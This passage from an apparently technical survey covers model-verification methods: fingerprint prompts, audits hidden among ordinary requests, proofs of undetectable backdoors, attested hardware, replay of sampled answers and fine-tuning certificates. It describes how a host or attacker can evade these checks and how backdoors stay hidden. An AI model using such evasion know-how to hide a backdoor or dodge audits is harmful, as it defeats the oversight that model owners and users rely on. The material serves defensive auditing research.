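Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the altered version and $\mathrm{sim}$ the cosine similarity. As printed, the formula lets the bonus add at most 0.05 to a length plotted on a scale from 1,800 to 2,500. Either the length was rescaled, or most of the improvement comes from starting with real text.

With the bonus, one prompt detected tampering in 27.6% of tests and five detected it in 93.4%. Bai and colleagues don't say which kind of tampering this was. The lowest rate for a single unconstrained prompt on Qwen-2.5-0.5B was 45.6%, so the bonus appears to make a prompt considerably less sensitive.

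The other remedy is to hide the optimised tokens among ordinary ones, which Hu and colleagues call contextual wrapping. They split the 20 tokens of a RESF prompt into four groups of five, place the groups at equal intervals in 100 tokens of normal instructions, and then optimise the groups together. ESF uses a similar arrangement. Both papers describe the wrapped prompts as still effective, but neither gives detection rates for them.

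Wrapping lowers the average perplexity partly by dilution. If the 100 ordinary tokens keep a perplexity of 21.67, the other 20 must have a perplexity of about 230 for the overall figure to be 32.19. That is far lower than 5,729, but still about ten times that of the surrounding text.

Bai and colleagues point out that cloud platforms mostly screen for harmful or private output and don't require inputs to look natural. This is a reasonable argument for using ESF against a host that isn't expecting a check. But a host that knows about the method has a reason to look for unnatural inputs, and the published detection rates don't cover that case.

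### Hiding among ordinary requests

An auditor can avoid the problem by not using optimised prompts. Zhu and colleagues took everyday prompts for their rank-based test from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Their test does all its repeated sampling on the auditor's local copy, where the host can't see it, whereas RESF's repeated queries are conspicuous.

Zhu and colleagues describe a dishonest host as a mixture of two models:

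$$\pi_{\text{host}}(y \mid x) = \big(1-q(x)\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + q(x)\,\pi_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the reference model's answers, $\pi_{\text{alt}}$ gives the substitute's, and $q(x)$ is the chance that prompt $x$ goes to the substitute. If the auditor draws prompts from the same distribution as ordinary users' prompts, the average of $q$ is the same for both. A host that routes prompts only by their content therefore can't reduce the expected share of the auditor's prompts that go to the substitute without reducing it equally for ordinary users.

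This argument fails if the audit prompts differ from real traffic in some other way. WildChat is public, so the host could recognize prompts taken from it, and an auditor would do better with recent conversations that users have agreed to share. The host might also identify audit queries by account instead of content. The auditor can reduce that risk by spreading queries over many ordinary accounts, regions and times, or by asking customers to contribute their own prompts and answers.

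Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method against an adversary who knows exactly how it works. Natural prompts also provide less evidence per query than optimised ones.

Bruckner similarly warns that distinctive prompts can fail against a provider that recognises them. His requests for a random number or a colour look innocent, but a provider could recognise them because the list is public and an audit repeats each question many times. An auditor who expects deliberate evasion would need private variants of the prompts, with a new baseline for each.

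### A limit that better prompts can't remove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the attacker's secret key can efficiently find a single input on which the original and altered models give different outputs.

A fingerprint needs an input on which the two models give different outputs. A sensitive sample misses weight changes in some directions, which a second sample may catch, but adding samples doesn't help against a backdoor of this kind. No feasible check that only queries the model can rule out such a backdoor, no matter how well the owner designs the inputs or how secret they are.

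The theorem assumes that the checker can only query the two models, but a fingerprint owner can also read the reference weights. That access is unlikely to help, because the reference weights contain no information about a key the attacker chose independently. The proof covers classifiers, so it doesn't automatically extend to language models that return sampled text, though there is no apparent reason they would be easier to check.

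The limit matters more for sabotage than for cost-cutting. A host that wants to save money runs a cheaper model, whose answers will differ from the original's on some ordinary prompts. A backdoored model that matches the original on every input a checker can find needs as much computation as the original, so running it doesn't save money.

The backdoors in the ESF and RESF experiments were much simpler. They came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, with no attempt to hide the change from a fingerprint check. The detection rates therefore apply to attackers who aren't trying to evade the check.

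The loyalty backdoor of Lamerton and Roger, described at the start, lies in between. Its average divergence is under 0.006 nats per token, so even a checker who knew the altered model's probabilities would need at least 500 tokens of everyday conversation to collect 3 nats of evidence. The change is therefore detectable in principle, but there seem to be no published tests of ESF or RESF against a model trained this way.

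Comparing hashes of the weights avoids the limit. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who can read all the weights and training data. That inspector has no clean copy to compare against, so the result doesn't weaken a hash check against a trusted reference. But inspecting a model before approval may not reveal what an untrusted trainer put into it.

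Goldwasser and colleagues consider three defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The first is to verify the training process, including the source of its randomness. The second is to train the model further, but they show that their query-proof backdoors can survive this. The third is to add random noise to each input before the model sees it, which can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it, so the noise doesn't guarantee protection.

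An owner who trusts the host but suspects an intruder can take the simpler step of reloading the reference weights regularly. If the owner suspects the host itself, they need evidence that queries alone can't provide.

### What a cooperating host can prove

Three kinds of evidence go further than a fingerprint, but each requires something from the host or from whoever fine-tuned the model.

| Evidence | What it needs | What it leaves open |
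|---|---|---|
| Hash inside attested hardware | Suitable chips, server code that outsiders can inspect, trust in the manufacturer | Hardware flaws and faults already in the reference model |
| Replaying the host's answers | A trusted copy of the weights, exact prompts and sampling settings, preferably a shared random seed | Answers that nobody replays and changes smaller than the noise |
| Drift certificate | Commitments to both sets of weights and a proof from the fine-tuner | What the permitted change does and whether the host serves that model |

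#### Hashing inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how a remote checker can check what runs inside it. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the loaded code and a fresh random number from the checker. The checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the hash with a trusted list, and uses the random number to confirm that the report is new.

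*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies this to a language model with secret weights. An open-source server runs in an isolated virtual machine with a compatible GPU, such as Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell. It hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the signed evidence. Outsiders can trust this hash, unlike one that a host reports, because they can read the server's code and the processor's signature shows that this code is running.

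In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the server hashes the weights once at startup, then issues signed statements that tie each answer to the model, the input and the system prompt. An earlier proposal, *Attestable Audits* (2025), also links the answer to the result of a safety audit. With a signature on every answer, customers can check the answers they actually use, so they no longer have to assume that test queries and everyday queries reach the same model.

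A hash taken at startup doesn't reflect later changes in memory, so the scheme relies on the server code and the isolation to prevent them. It also relies on the chip manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe.

Two honest parties can quantise the same model and get different files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that when a model was rebuilt on an Arm processor with default compiler settings, about 0.22% of the weights differed from a reference build. Turning off one compiler option made the files identical on both platforms tested. The owner can avoid this problem by approving and hashing the finished quantised file. *Attestable Audits* instead proposes quantising inside the trusted environment and publishing a signed record that links the hashes of the original and quantised models.

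#### Replaying answers despite numerical noise

Inference verification checks answers by recomputing them on a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* makes this work for sampled text by having the host and the verifier share a random seed. Many inference engines sample by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

$$s_i = z_i + T g_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ the noise. With the same seed, both sides get the same $g_i$, so only numerical differences in the logits can lead to different tokens. In the DiFR experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

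Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 5.3, 5.2 and 2.1 for three tokens. If the host returned the second token, its gap of 0.1 from the highest total could easily come from rounding, whereas the third token's gap of 3.2 would be strong evidence of a different model or different settings. DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines. Those averages vary more when GPU types differ, which made a temperature change of 0.1 hard to detect on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model.

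A host can also send compressed copies of the model's internal signals along with its answers. DiFR's version detected 4-bit quantisation from two output tokens. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared such signals for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, and found that quantisation changed them much more than switching hardware did. But matching signals don't verify the sampling, because they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it chose those words.

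Unlike a prepared fingerprint, replay lets the verifier choose which everyday answers to check after the host has given them, so the host can't treat the tested requests differently. This also helps against the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. The verifier can't find a triggering input, but the attacker has to send one to use the backdoor, and the trusted copy will answer it differently. If the verifier replays a random 1% of all answers, it has a 63% chance of checking at least one of 100 uses of the backdoor, but a single use would probably go unnoticed. The verifier also needs access to everyone's traffic, which raises privacy problems.

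The verifier also needs the weights, so customers of a closed model would depend on an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the host had computed an answer correctly without revealing the weights, but these proofs are still too slow to be practical. DiFR cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

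#### Certificates for permitted fine-tuning

Hashing and replay both compare the served model with one fixed version. An owner who allows fine-tuning needs to know whether the new weights stay within agreed limits. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose certificates for three kinds of limit on the change $\Delta = W^* - W_0$, where $W_0$ is the original set of weights and $W^*$ the new one:

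$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_F \le \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(\Delta) \le r, \qquad \lVert \Delta \rVert_0 \le k$$

A fine-tuner's change to the weights can be limited by its total size, by its rank, as in LoRA, or by the number of weights that differ. The original provider and the fine-tuner each publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that ties the publisher to specific weights without revealing them. The fine-tuner then proves that the difference between the two sets of weights is within the limit, without revealing the weights.

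For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA, the proof took 6.2 minutes to make and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full difference. A hash is only 32 bytes but can't distinguish a permitted update from any other change. The prototype simulates one of its main cryptographic components, so the timings are provisional. The rank proof requires an exact match, and merging a LoRA update into weights stored in 16 bits would introduce rounding errors that raise the rank.

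The printed guarantee for the size limit needs correcting before anyone relies on it. The fine-tuner multiplies each weight's change by a random $+1$ or $-1$, adds up the results, and proves that the total is below a threshold. Shang and colleagues repeat this 40 times and report that the check rejected changes of size $1.5\epsilon$ in 498 of 500 trials. But with their stated error setting of 0.5%, the printed formula gives a threshold of about $4.4\epsilon$. A change of size $1.5\epsilon$ spread over many weights would exceed that threshold in at least one of the 40 repetitions only about 13% of the time, so the reported result must come from a different threshold or test.

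A sound certificate limits how the weights change but doesn't limit what the model does, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. The LoRA backdoors in the ESF and RESF experiments could satisfy a rank limit as easily as harmless LoRA training does. The proof also covers only the weights the fine-tuner committed to, and the host may answer queries with different ones. To show that it uses the committed weights, the host would have to load them inside attested hardware or let a verifier replay its answers.
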